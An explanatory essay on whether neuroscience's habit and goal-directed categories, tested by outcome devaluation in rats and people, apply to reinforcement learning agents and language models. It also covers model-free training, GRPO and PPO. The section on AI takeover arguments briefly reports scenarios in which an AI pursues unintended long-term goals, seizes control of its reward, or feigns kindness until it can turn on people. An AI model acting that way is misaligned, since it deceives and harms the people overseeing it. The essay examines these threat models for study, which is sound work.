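# Whether habit and goal-directed control, as neuroscience defines them, apply to language models and reinforcement learning agents

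## What the two categories mean and how AI systems learn

Neuroscientists and psychologists divide learned behaviour into habits and goal-directed actions. A habit is a learned action that a cue triggers and that continues even after its outcome has lost its value. A goal-directed action is one that an agent chooses because it expects the action to produce a certain outcome and currently wants that outcome. These definitions grew out of experiments on rats around 1980, and researchers have since applied them to monkeys and people. More recently, people debating artificial intelligence (AI) have used the two terms to describe trained neural networks. The question is whether a chatbot or a game-playing program acts for the sake of results or responds to cues in ways that earned a high score in training. Whether the terms fit these systems depends largely on their original meanings.

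### Outcome devaluation

A hungry rat in a small chamber learns that pressing a lever brings food pellets, and soon presses steadily. This behavior alone doesn't show whether the rat is acting to get the food. In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theories in psychology held that experience strengthens a connection between a situation and a movement, so that the chamber eventually triggers the pressing without any expectation of food. Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, held instead that the animals form a map of their surroundings and use it to find their way. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace the modern experiments back to this dispute. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the food's value to the rat after it has learned to press, and see whether the pressing changes too.

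Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats that earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whether or not they pressed. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the procedure and identifies the foods as sugar pellets and grain pellets. Once the rats had learned to press, the experimenters removed the lever. They then made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, and repeated this until the rats would no longer touch it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever and let the rats press freely, but delivered neither food. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food.

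The control group rules out general sickness and a dulled appetite as explanations for the difference, because both groups had been ill and both had gone off a food they used to eat. The groups differed only in whether the food they now disliked was the one the lever had produced. Adams and Dickinson got the same result whether they gave the two foods on separate days or alternated them within a session, and further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

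The test withholds food so that nothing during it can teach the rat that pressing now leads to a bad result. If pellets kept arriving, even a rat that never anticipated anything would press less after tasting a few disgusting ones. Without pellets, a rat that holds back has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that the lever produces sugar pellets, and that sugar pellets are now revolting. Psychologists call this an extinction test, because the response gradually dies out when no reward follows it. Both groups slow down for that reason, so the evidence is the difference between them.

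Stopping shows fairly clearly that the agent meets two conditions set out in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). It knows that the action leads to the outcome, and it can evaluate that outcome in light of its present needs and use the evaluation to decide whether to act. Continuing is supposed to show the opposite. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021), a rat with a habit keeps pressing for a pellet it would reject if offered one, because the surroundings trigger the response directly.

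Continuing is weaker evidence than stopping, though, because it is the absence of an effect. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that an animal may fail to adjust because it is confused, because it never learned which action produced which food, or because it is trying things out after noticing that food has stopped coming. Studies with few animals can also miss a real difference. So under this test, behavior counts as a habit when an experimenter has looked for goal-directed control and not found it.

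A rat may also keep pressing because it has not yet discovered that the food is bad. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They then made the rats ill once. In a test the next day, the rats cut back on whichever action came second, closest to the reward, but performed the first at the normal rate. They cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water again after the illness. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a change in a reward's value affects actions some distance from the reward only after the animal has experienced the new value. Experimenters therefore have to check that the outcome has lost its value for the animal.

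Illness is one of two common ways to devalue a food. The other is satiety, in which the experimenter lets the animal eat its fill of one food just before the test, lowering its appetite for that food in particular. Watson and colleagues note that researchers studying habits mostly prefer illness, because feeding an animal beforehand may itself change the situation and bring back goal-directed control.

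In a follow-up published in 1982, Adams varied the amount of training, giving one group of rats 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and another group 500. The rats with 100 presses pressed less once the food had lost its value, as in the earlier experiment. Those with 500 pressed just as much for the devalued food as for food that was still good. Habitual and goal-directed actions differ in what controls them, but they can look the same. The lever and the movement were the same in both groups, and an observer could not have told from the training sessions which rats had a habit.

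Adams suggested that the heavily trained rats might still expect something when they press. Early in training, a rat would expect a pellet with a particular taste and texture, but after long training it would expect only something good. The rat associates the illness with the taste, so the illness would then not reduce its pressing. On this reading, the overtrained rat's pressing is not quite a bare link between cue and movement, because the rat still expects a good outcome.

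Whether repetition produces a habit depends partly on how the action is rewarded. Several attempts to show goal-directed lever pressing in rats failed before 1981, and Perez and Dickinson attribute this to the use of interval schedules, in which a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. On a ratio schedule, the rate of food is Y = nB, where B is the rate of pressing and n is the chance that a press produces food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. On an interval schedule, the rate of food soon levels off as the rat presses faster, and beyond that point changes in pressing speed make hardly any difference. Perez and Dickinson argue that animals learn what their actions bring about by detecting this correlation between pressing and food, and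 that habit takes over where the correlation is weak. They also report that rats with a choice of two levers for two different foods stay goal-directed even on interval schedules.

Bouton favours a different explanation, based on attention. In experiments from Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still stopped pressing when the food lost its value, although about 360 rewarded presses can be enough for a habit when rats press freely with no signal. Habit formation depended on how predictable the reward was. Rats formed a habit when they earned food during every tone, but not when they earned it during a random half of the tones. Bouton proposes that an animal stops attending to its actions once the reward is certain. Which explanation is right is not settled, but both imply that no fixed number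 of repetitions turns an action into a habit. The change is also not permanent, since an unexpected reward or a move to a different chamber can restore goal-directed control. The link between practice and habit is even less certain in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by long training and failed each time.

### Contingency degradation

Devaluation changes what the animal wants. A second test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as ever and breaks the link between the action and the food. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, give the usual definition of contingency as a difference between two probabilities:

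contingency = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, without the action)

The rat study *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* shows how an experimenter can reduce this number to zero. In ordinary training, the rat has a 1-in-20 chance of getting a pellet in each second in which it presses the lever and no chance in a second without a press, so the contingency is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. To degrade the contingency, the experimenters also deliver the same kind of pellet with a 1-in-20 chance in each second without a press, which reduces it to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

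Pressing still produces food just as often as before, so the rat would have little reason to slow down if reward only strengthened whatever movement came just before it. But a rat that presses because pressing brings food has good reason to slow down, since it can now get the same food without pressing.

Coutureau and colleagues ran a version of this test in which each rat received pellets whenever a partner in another chamber earned them, regardless of its own behaviour. Normal rats gradually stopped pressing. Rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, kept pressing at a high rate, even in a test without food the next day. But when pressing postponed the food, the rats with damage learned to hold back as well as normal rats did, so their difficulty was specific to the case in which pressing had stopped making any difference.

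In principle, an action counts as a habit if neither devaluation nor degradation changes it, but Watson and colleagues observe that most research relies on devaluation alone.

Lesion studies, in which researchers damage a small brain region and observe what changes, suggest that habit and goal-directed control are distinct kinds of control, not just labels for poor and good performance. Killcross and Coutureau reported in *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats* (2003) that rats with damage to the prelimbic area ignored the food's value even after little training, when normal rats still respond to it. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area stay sensitive to the food's value even after long training. Different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, also support different kinds of control. Yin, Knowlton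 and Balleine showed in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation* (2004) that damage to its outer part disrupts habit formation. Dolan and Dayan report from other experiments that damage to its inner part makes habits appear early. In a healthy animal both kinds of control probably operate together, and Watson and colleagues think that observed behaviour often falls somewhere between the two.

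### How AI systems learn

The AI systems in this debate are neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that determine which output each input produces, and a large network has billions of them. Developers start with random weights and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve a score or reduce an error, which is called the training objective. The objective is part of the training program and lies outside the network. The trained network need not represent it, just as a rat need not represent the schedule on which an experimenter delivers food pellets.

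A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does given what it observes. In an AI system, the trained network is the policy. Dolan and Dayan also use the word for animals, to mean a choice of action for each state the animal may be in.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the training method most like the lever experiments. An agent learning to play a video game starts with random weights, so its first moves are close to random. The game gives it a numerical reward, such as a point for every target hit. After each batch of play, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make moves that led to more reward than usual more likely and moves that led to less reward less likely. After enough rounds, often many millions, the agent may play well. Its skill comes from this history of reward, within the limits set by the network's design. The rat, by contrast, is already hungry and ready to like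 sugar when it enters the chamber, and no experimenter had to give it either trait.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, begin differently. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If p was 0.5, the error is about 0.7, and if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the same prediction slightly better. At this stage, the network's outputs don't change the text that follows, which is already written, and they earn no reward comparable to the pellet.

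Later, during RL fine-tuning, the model produces whole answers. Human raters, a second network trained to imitate their judgments, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly, then score the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns from reward, as the game-playing agent does, but it already writes fluently and has learned a great deal from human text about how people talk, plan and behave. When such a model does something that looks purposeful, the pattern may come from the reward, the human text, or both.

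Developers then deploy the model, usually with its weights fixed, so every user gets the same weights and conversations don't change them. The context does vary. It is the text or observations the model is currently working from, such as the user's messages, its own earlier replies, and any documents or search results it has been given. A change in context can change behaviour a great deal. For example, if a user mentions halfway through a conversation that a certain shop has closed, the model may stop recommending it. Researchers call this in-context learning. Because the weights haven't changed, the model may well recommend the shop again in a new conversation without that message. By contrast, a rat that has fallen ill after eating sugar pellets keeps its aversion when it moves from one chamber to another. This is an example of continual learning, a lasting change that an agent undergoes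 from its own experience throughout its life or use.

The rat had an appetite that illness or a full stomach could take away, and a history of being rewarded for pressing the lever. It also kept learning after it had been trained to press. It found out that the pellets had become disgusting, or it noticed, while the sessions were still running, that food now came without pressing. An RL agent has a history of reward but no hunger. A language model's history of reward begins only after long training on other people's text, and its weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Neuroscience defines habit and goal-directed action in terms of cues, outcomes, expectations and present wants, without mentioning bodies or lifelong learning. But the experiments that made these terms precise all used subjects with bodily needs, a history of rewarded action and brains that kept changing. This leaves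 open which of these features the two categories depend on for their meaning, and which merely happened to be true of the animals tested.

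## Three views on whether the categories transfer

### Why people make the comparison

The question comes up mostly in arguments about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, describes two such arguments. In the one from Evan Hubinger, training gives a system a long-term goal that its developers never intended, and the system behaves well only as a means to that goal. In the one from Ajeya Cotra, a system learns to want reward itself and tries to seize control of whatever provides it. Both arguments depend on an assumption the essay calls Consequentialist Planning. Under this assumption, training by default gives a policy preferences about how the world turns out that extend beyond the current training episode and stay the same across tasks, and the policy chooses its outputs because it judges that they will best satisfy those preferences.

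Choosing outputs for their expected results is close to what neuroscientists mean by goal-directed action, which does not require fixed preferences about the far future. A rat can pass the devaluation test without them. *Two Tales* grants that future AI systems will probably pursue goals flexibly, but suggests that the prompt may set those goals, such as getting a user to a meeting on time, and that they may change with the next prompt. So a network could be goal-directed in the laboratory sense and still lack the fixed, long-term preferences that the takeover stories depend on.

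A common objection to these stories is that training may not produce much pursuit of outcomes at all. It may instead produce a heuristic policy, which responds to features of the situation without predicting and comparing results. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves and replies. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from situations to good responses and then applies it. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over many uses that each take little. Millidge thinks that the classic picture of dangerous AI is a direct optimiser of unlimited power, whereas almost all of today's machine learning is amortised. Amortised agents "repeat and generalize behaviours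 at test-time that led to reward in the past".

Millidge then compares them with people, who act on autopilot when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy. Seth Herd, who spent years modelling the brain's decision-making, explicitly makes the link to habit in *Steering subsystems: capabilities, agency, and alignment*. Herd describes the usual way of training RL agents, in which one part of the system learns to predict reward and its predictions train the policy. "In humans, we call this type of learning and behavior habitual," Herd writes, and adds that most RL agents learn only this way.

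The animal experiments can be used to argue against AI catastrophe, though neither Millidge nor Herd does so. This is a rough reconstruction of the argument from different writers' claims. Takeover scenarios require systems that choose actions for their outcomes. An animal rewarded long enough for the same action can come to perform it regardless of the outcome. Developers also train networks by rewarding outputs, on a far larger scale. So a trained network may be a collection of responses that once earned reward, with nothing in it that pursues reward or any other result.

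In Adams's 1982 experiment, reward first produced goal-directed action, and rats ignored the food's loss of value only after long training. The animal evidence therefore shows that reward training can produce habits, but it gives little reason to expect that it usually will.

Developers can also add kinds of control that training leaves out, and Herd describes two. A system can look ahead and pick the action whose predicted result it values most, or it can choose an explicit goal and break it into smaller ones. Language models can already do the second when prompted to write a plan and then work through the steps. Herd expects developers to find such additions hard to resist, because they make systems more capable. Millidge also thinks the most likely design for advanced AI is mainly amortised, with some direct optimisation. The comparison with habit may therefore not hold for the product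 that a company builds around a network, even if it holds for the network itself.

### The categories as tests of behaviour

Some people think the two terms apply to machines without difficulty. They argue that habit and goal-directed action are defined by how behaviour responds when an outcome changes in value, and that this definition doesn't require a biological system. They conclude that the categories apply to any system on which an experimenter can run a devaluation test. Researchers who run such tests on neural networks rely on this reasoning.

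Such a test can reveal differences that ordinary behaviour doesn't show. In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Adam Shimi uses an example from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, about two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out its best move from the rules by considering every way the game could go. The other looks up its move in a giant table. The two can play exactly alike, so watching ordinary games won't reveal which is which. But if an experimenter gives both programs a new rule, that three in a row loses, the first will start to avoid rows and the second will play as before. Devaluation works the same way on rats, and it can distinguish the two programs even though neither has a body.

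Shimi came across a section on habitual and goal-directed behaviour in a standard reinforcement learning textbook, and asks whether psychologists and AI safety researchers mean the same thing by "goal-directed". Shimi concludes that the two meanings are linked but probably not identical. Some policies don't fit well into either of the psychologists' categories. For example, a robot that twitches constantly isn't pursuing a goal, but it hasn't learned a habit either, since a habit at least suited the situation in which the animal learned it. In the discussion, a reply apparently from Shah suggests a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed thinking, with no clear dividing point.

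Contingency degradation, the other test from the animal laboratory, also has a counterpart in AI research. The test makes food arrive whether or not a rat presses, to see if the rat changes its behaviour. Herd cites much the same criterion from *Discovering Agents*, a DeepMind paper, which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects. A commenter on *An ML interpretation of shard theory* proposes running conditioning experiments on RL agents. Shard theory holds that reward training builds up many separate influences on behaviour, each active in certain contexts. This reminds the commenter of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained what animals do by their past conditioning, and they joke that researchers are now programming agents for which behaviourism is true. Another commenter replies that behaviourism is wrong and that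 shard theory differs from it in important ways.

Some parts of these experiments are easier with machines. An experimenter can run the same weights thousands of times from an identical state, so small samples need not be a problem. The results are harder to interpret. Herd gives the example of a person who opens the fridge in passing, whether or not they are hungry. This looks like a habit. With enough experience, though, the person learns that opening the fridge on a full stomach brings no reward and stops doing it, because fullness has become another cue. Behaviour can therefore follow the current value of an outcome without any prediction of that outcome, if training covered the change in value. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a loss of value that the system did not encounter in training, which is hard to arrange for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

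*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines an optimiser by the algorithm inside it, not by what it does. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the cap's designer who searched for a way to do that. A devaluation test is better evidence than good results alone, since a bottle cap would fail it. Still, passing the test is only evidence about the internal algorithm, so someone who defines goals by internal structure will want to examine that structure as well.

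Philosophers have asked a related question, whether AI systems act at all. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but that systems trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with correct answers, are not. Both kinds meet a condition for agency that he takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for, and Butlin argues that it produces systems that use their outputs' effects on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. A supervised system only learns to give better outputs to individual inputs.

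By this criterion, a language model that has only been pretrained has a weak claim to be an agent, since it learned to predict text that its outputs never affected. RL fine-tuning would strengthen the claim. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin allows for several forms of agency. On this account, artificial RL systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, and those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

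Butlin supports the idea that concepts developed for animals can apply to machines, but the forms of agency in that account do not correspond to habit and goal-directed control. A rat that presses a lever out of habit would count as a minimal agent, because it learned to press when pressing was rewarded, but it would fail the devaluation test. Choosing actions by searching ahead is much closer to goal-directed control. Anyone who cites Butlin to show that AI systems act for outcomes therefore has to say which form of agency they mean.

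### Brains and language models as different kinds of learner

Steven Byrnes, who studies the neuroscience of motivation with future AI in mind, is the main source for the opposing view. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that brains and current language models get their abilities in fundamentally different ways. An animal learns competent behaviour from reward, which depends on innate drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and it keeps learning throughout its life. A current language model, Byrnes holds, gets nearly all its competence by imitating human text and lacks people's capacity for open-ended learning. Habit and goal-directed action are categories of animal behaviour, and on this view there is no reason to expect the same division in a system built and trained so differently.

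People may want two things from the comparison, a pair of labels and a set of expectations about how machines will behave. If a language model goes on recommending a product after learning that it is worthless, an experimenter can call that a habit, and Byrnes's account gives no reason to object. The expectations might be that long training makes behaviour more automatic, or that a system trained by reward will form habits because rats do. These rest on what scientists know about animals, and they carry over only if the machine resembles the animal in the ways that matter. The case for applying the tests to any learner supports using the labels, but Byrnes's case counts against the expectations, and the reconstructed argument about catastrophe depends on them.

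The difference also affects how to interpret a test result. Byrnes thinks that a model acquires human-like desires, habits and beliefs when it learns to behave like people, because these underlie the behaviour it imitates. If a language model persists with a pointless action, reward may have reinforced the action, or the model may be doing what a person in the text would have done. The second explanation doesn't apply to a laboratory rat.

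*Foom & Doom 2* predicts that AI will shift to what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can invent new sciences and carry through large projects using the same algorithmic tricks that let human brains do so. It would not be a copy of a brain and need not have human drives. It would learn from reward, build a model of the world and plan with it, so it would be more like MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, than like a chatbot. Its desires would come from a reward function that programmers write. Byrnes believes that unless someone finds new ways to design that function, such an AI would treat people as resources and pretend to be kind until it had a chance to turn on them.

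Byrnes uses the contrast with brains to explain both why today's language models seem fairly nice and why later systems may not be. The contrast also explains Byrnes's interest in rats, since the animal findings might apply to future brain-like AI. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* discusses devaluation research, which Byrnes cares about in the hope of learning to control the motivations of such systems.

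*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, starts from a similar contrast but reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It argues that genes gave people their values through reward circuits in the brain, and that there are technical reasons not to expect anything similar in neural networks. The essay offers this as a reason to doubt some well-known stories about AI developing dangerous goals. But this difference between brains and networks doesn't by itself show which is safer.

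Byrnes's position also applies to some models more than others. Byrnes concedes that developers now put more computation into RL fine-tuning, and that imitation might one day stop being the main source of a language model's abilities. The more that happens, the better the comparison with an animal trained by reward. The position is therefore stronger for the older chatbots Byrnes mainly had in mind than for models that have since learned long tasks by trial and error.

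### Doubts within habit research

The division between habit and goal-directed control may also be too poorly established in neuroscience to support an argument in another field. The reconstructed argument depends on repetition turning goal-directed actions into habits. Experimenters have shown this in rats, but the evidence in people once came from a single experiment with 31 participants, which Tricomi and colleagues published in 2009. After eating their fill of a snack, participants who had trained for three days kept pressing a key to get it, while those who had trained for one day pressed less.

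Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments, with 304 participants in all. Two of the experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Amounts of training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected the shocks to one wrist |
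| 1B | 72 | Press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 2 | 43 | Press the correct key to earn picture coins | 32 or 160 trials per cue, in the same people | Experimenters announced that some coins now cost points |
| 3A | 64 | Press keys for M&Ms or Fritos | 1 day or 3 days (on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses) | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
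| 3B | 51 | Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 1 day or 3 days (on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses) | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In 1A, responding fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. But none of the experiments gave good evidence that longer training made people less sensitive to the loss of value. Experiment 1B came closest, with a result just short of the usual significance threshold, but its most heavily trained group was no less sensitive than its least trained. Experiments 2, 3A and 3B gave moderate evidence that the amount of training made no difference, since their results were about four times as probable if it made no difference as if it did.

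De Wit and colleagues caution that habits may have been present without growing as training continued, since people did keep responding to some extent for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially in the two snack experiments. Three days may also be too short, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. Alternatively, people may form habits readily but override them whenever they pay attention. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made overriding habits harder, and de Wit and colleagues suggest that future experiments add distractions or stress.

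Other habit researchers have defended the division while accepting that it is less clear-cut. Watson and colleagues point to a study by Pool and colleagues (2021) in which about a third of the participants responded much more for the food they still wanted than for the devalued food, while the other two-thirds responded about equally for both. The group average still showed a clear effect of devaluation, so researchers using the usual analysis would have classified the whole group as goal-directed. Experiments that compare group averages, as de Wit's did, may therefore miss habits in many participants. Watson and colleagues describe these findings as largely exploratory. They put more weight on the separate brain circuits for the two kinds of control, and on an experiment by Gremel and Costa, who trained mice to make essentially the same lever press for the same pellet as a habit in one setting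 and as a goal-directed action in another.

The two kinds of control may also work at different levels of a single activity. Watson and colleagues describe Balleine and Dezfouli's proposal that habits are sequences of actions that goal-directed control triggers. For example, someone decides to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work, gets into the car, and then drives straight to work out of habit. If this is right, it may be a mistake to ask whether a whole system is habitual or goal-directed. An AI agent could choose its aims by their expected results and carry out each step habitually, or the reverse.

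Researchers also define habit differently. Some health psychologists ask people how automatic an action feels, while researchers who study skills measure speed. A reviewer of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* lists fast execution, movements that hardly vary and the grouping of actions into chunks. Speed is a poor measure of habit in a language model, which does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token. In an Oxford thesis, Collingwood (2025) describes a long-standing mismatch between experimenters, who define habits as independent of reward, and computational modellers, who mostly represent them with algorithms that learn from reward. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call key parts of the usual match between habits and those algorithms "tenuous". These specialists are criticising the version of the theory that AI researchers are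 most likely to know.

These findings weaken the precedent more than the tests. If experimenters can't reliably turn people's actions into habits by repetition, nobody should rely on a general law that repeated reward ends in habit, least of all for a system unlike any animal. But in the same experiments, people adjusted without feedback when the value of an outcome changed. De Wit and colleagues conclude that current devaluation tasks mainly measure goal-directed control. A clear change in a machine's behaviour after devaluation would therefore be worth taking seriously as evidence of such control, while a failure to change would need much more investigation before anyone called it a habit.

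### Where the views part

People who hold these views disagree about four matters of fact and definition:

1. **What "model-free" means.** Herd and Millidge link model-free training to habit-like behaviour. The reply apparently from Shah holds that powerful agents trained this way usually seem goal-directed too.
2. **Where reward sits.** An animal carries its reward circuits in its brain, while developers keep the training objective outside the network. Byrnes treats reward as the source of an animal's desires, whereas a purely behavioural test takes no account of where it comes from.
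3. **What imitation does.** A language model may have copied purposeful or habitual behaviour from human text without ever being rewarded for it.
4. **Whether learning has to continue.** Rats learn about the devalued food with the same brain that learned to press the lever. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, and can register a change in value only through its context.

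## Three meanings of "model-free"

Part of the disagreement about model-free training arises because "model-free" has three meanings. In machine learning, it describes a way of training. In neuroscience, it refers to a theory of what a habit is. In informal talk about AI, it can mean that a system reacts without looking ahead. An argument that switches between these meanings may look sound when it isn't.

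### A way of training

A model here is anything that lets an agent predict the results of its actions. Model-free training improves an agent from experience without an explicit model, by updating either a table of values or the weights of a network.

Some of these methods learn values. A popular one, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for every action in every situation. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, write its update as:

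Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action the agent took, and Q(s, a) is its stored estimate of all the reward that will follow. The arrow means "replace with". The reward just received is r, the new situation is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action a′ available there. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed part is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. Researchers call this a temporal-difference update because it compares estimates from two successive moments. The agent uses its estimate for the next moment in place of the rewards still to come, so it can learn before the final outcome is known.

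A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the total reward that followed, α is again a learning rate, and b is a baseline, such as the reward the agent usually gets. The update makes the action more likely if R is above the baseline and less likely if R is below it.

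This rule does not require the agent to store the value of any action. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), such methods typically learn neither a model of the environment nor a value function.

Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to fine-tune language models with RL. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the situation, and the next token as the action. The methods differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a value function, called a critic, alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic, which *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) describes as running against the general trend in reinforcement learning. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides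 by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The group average estimates how well the policy does on that prompt, which is a value. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. But the training program computes the average from the sampled answers, and the policy doesn't use it when choosing a token. PPO's critic likewise helps train the policy but isn't needed to run it. A network might still learn to represent values internally, which the method neither requires nor rules out.

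"Model-free" in this sense can also apply to one part of a system that plans. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches ahead using a hand-coded model of the game, and value estimates from model-free training help guide the search.

### A theory of habit

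Neuroscientists used the temporal-difference update to explain how animals form habits. On this theory, the brain stores a running estimate of how good each action has been and repeats the actions with high estimates. Dolan and Dayan describe this as replacing computation with memory, because the animal doesn't have to simulate the future each time it acts. They also cite much evidence that brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons signal the prediction error that trains these estimates. The estimates, called cached values, sum up past reward without recording which outcome brought it, so learning that the outcome has gone bad can't change them until the animal acts and experiences the result. This would explain why a heavily trained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

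Here "model-free" describes what happens at the moment of choice. Morris and Cushman apply it to a controller that neither stores nor uses information about what its actions lead to. Their example is a drive to work. A model-based driver knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street, the fastest route, while a model-free driver has learned only that turning left at this junction is good.

For a single choice, the model-based driver's calculation is:

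Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, V(o) is what that outcome is worth to the agent now, and Σ means the sum over all possible outcomes. For a longer plan, the agent repeats the calculation for the choices available after each outcome. Each calculation uses the current V(o), so a change in an outcome's worth affects the next choice.

Morris and Cushman assume that cached values correspond to habit. Miller and colleagues doubt this, partly because a habit may form through repetition alone. Morris and Cushman write that if the assumption is wrong, their findings concern some other kind of unplanned behaviour.

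### A style of behaviour

The informal meaning appears in teaching. *Model-Based RL*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, pairs three ways of deciding what to do with three pieces of mathematics: "Thinking" with a model that predicts the next situation, "Emotions/Intuition" with value functions, and "Reflexes/Habits" with a policy, a function from situation to action. This doesn't match the neuroscience, in which habits are based on the value functions that the slides assign to intuition.

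Botvinick and colleagues define model-free algorithms as ones that "learn a direct mapping from perceptual inputs to action outputs". This is fine as a description of training, but "direct mapping" also suggests a reflex. Every policy maps inputs to outputs, even the policy of a chess program that examines a million positions before it moves, and the notation π(a | s) doesn't specify how much computation happens in between. Botvinick and colleagues also report that something like planning can arise inside networks after model-free training.

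"Heuristic policy" is a clearer term than "model-free" for a trained network that merely reacts. The term describes what the network does, which can't be established from the name of the training method.

### A worked example with two levers

Suppose an agent can press lever A, which yields food with probability 0.8, or lever B, which yields sugar water with probability 0.5. Each outcome is worth 1. Consider two learners after long practice. A model-based learner stores the outcomes and their probabilities, and calculates a value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for B. A cached learner stores roughly the same two values, but not the outcomes or probabilities that explain them. If each picks the lever with the higher value, both press A.

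Food then becomes worth 0, and both learners discover this away from the levers. The model-based learner calculates 0.8 × 0 = 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so it switches to B at its next choice. The cached learner still has 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, so it presses A. Its value for A hasn't been updated because it hasn't pressed A since the food lost its value.

If it carries on pressing and receiving worthless food, it will learn. No further choice follows the press, so the temporal-difference update shrinks to Q(A) ← Q(A) + α [0 − Q(A)]. With a learning rate of 0.1, each press removes a tenth of the remaining value:

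| Presses of A since food lost its value | Cached value of A | Cached value of B | Lever it chooses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | A |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.50 | A |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | A |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | B |

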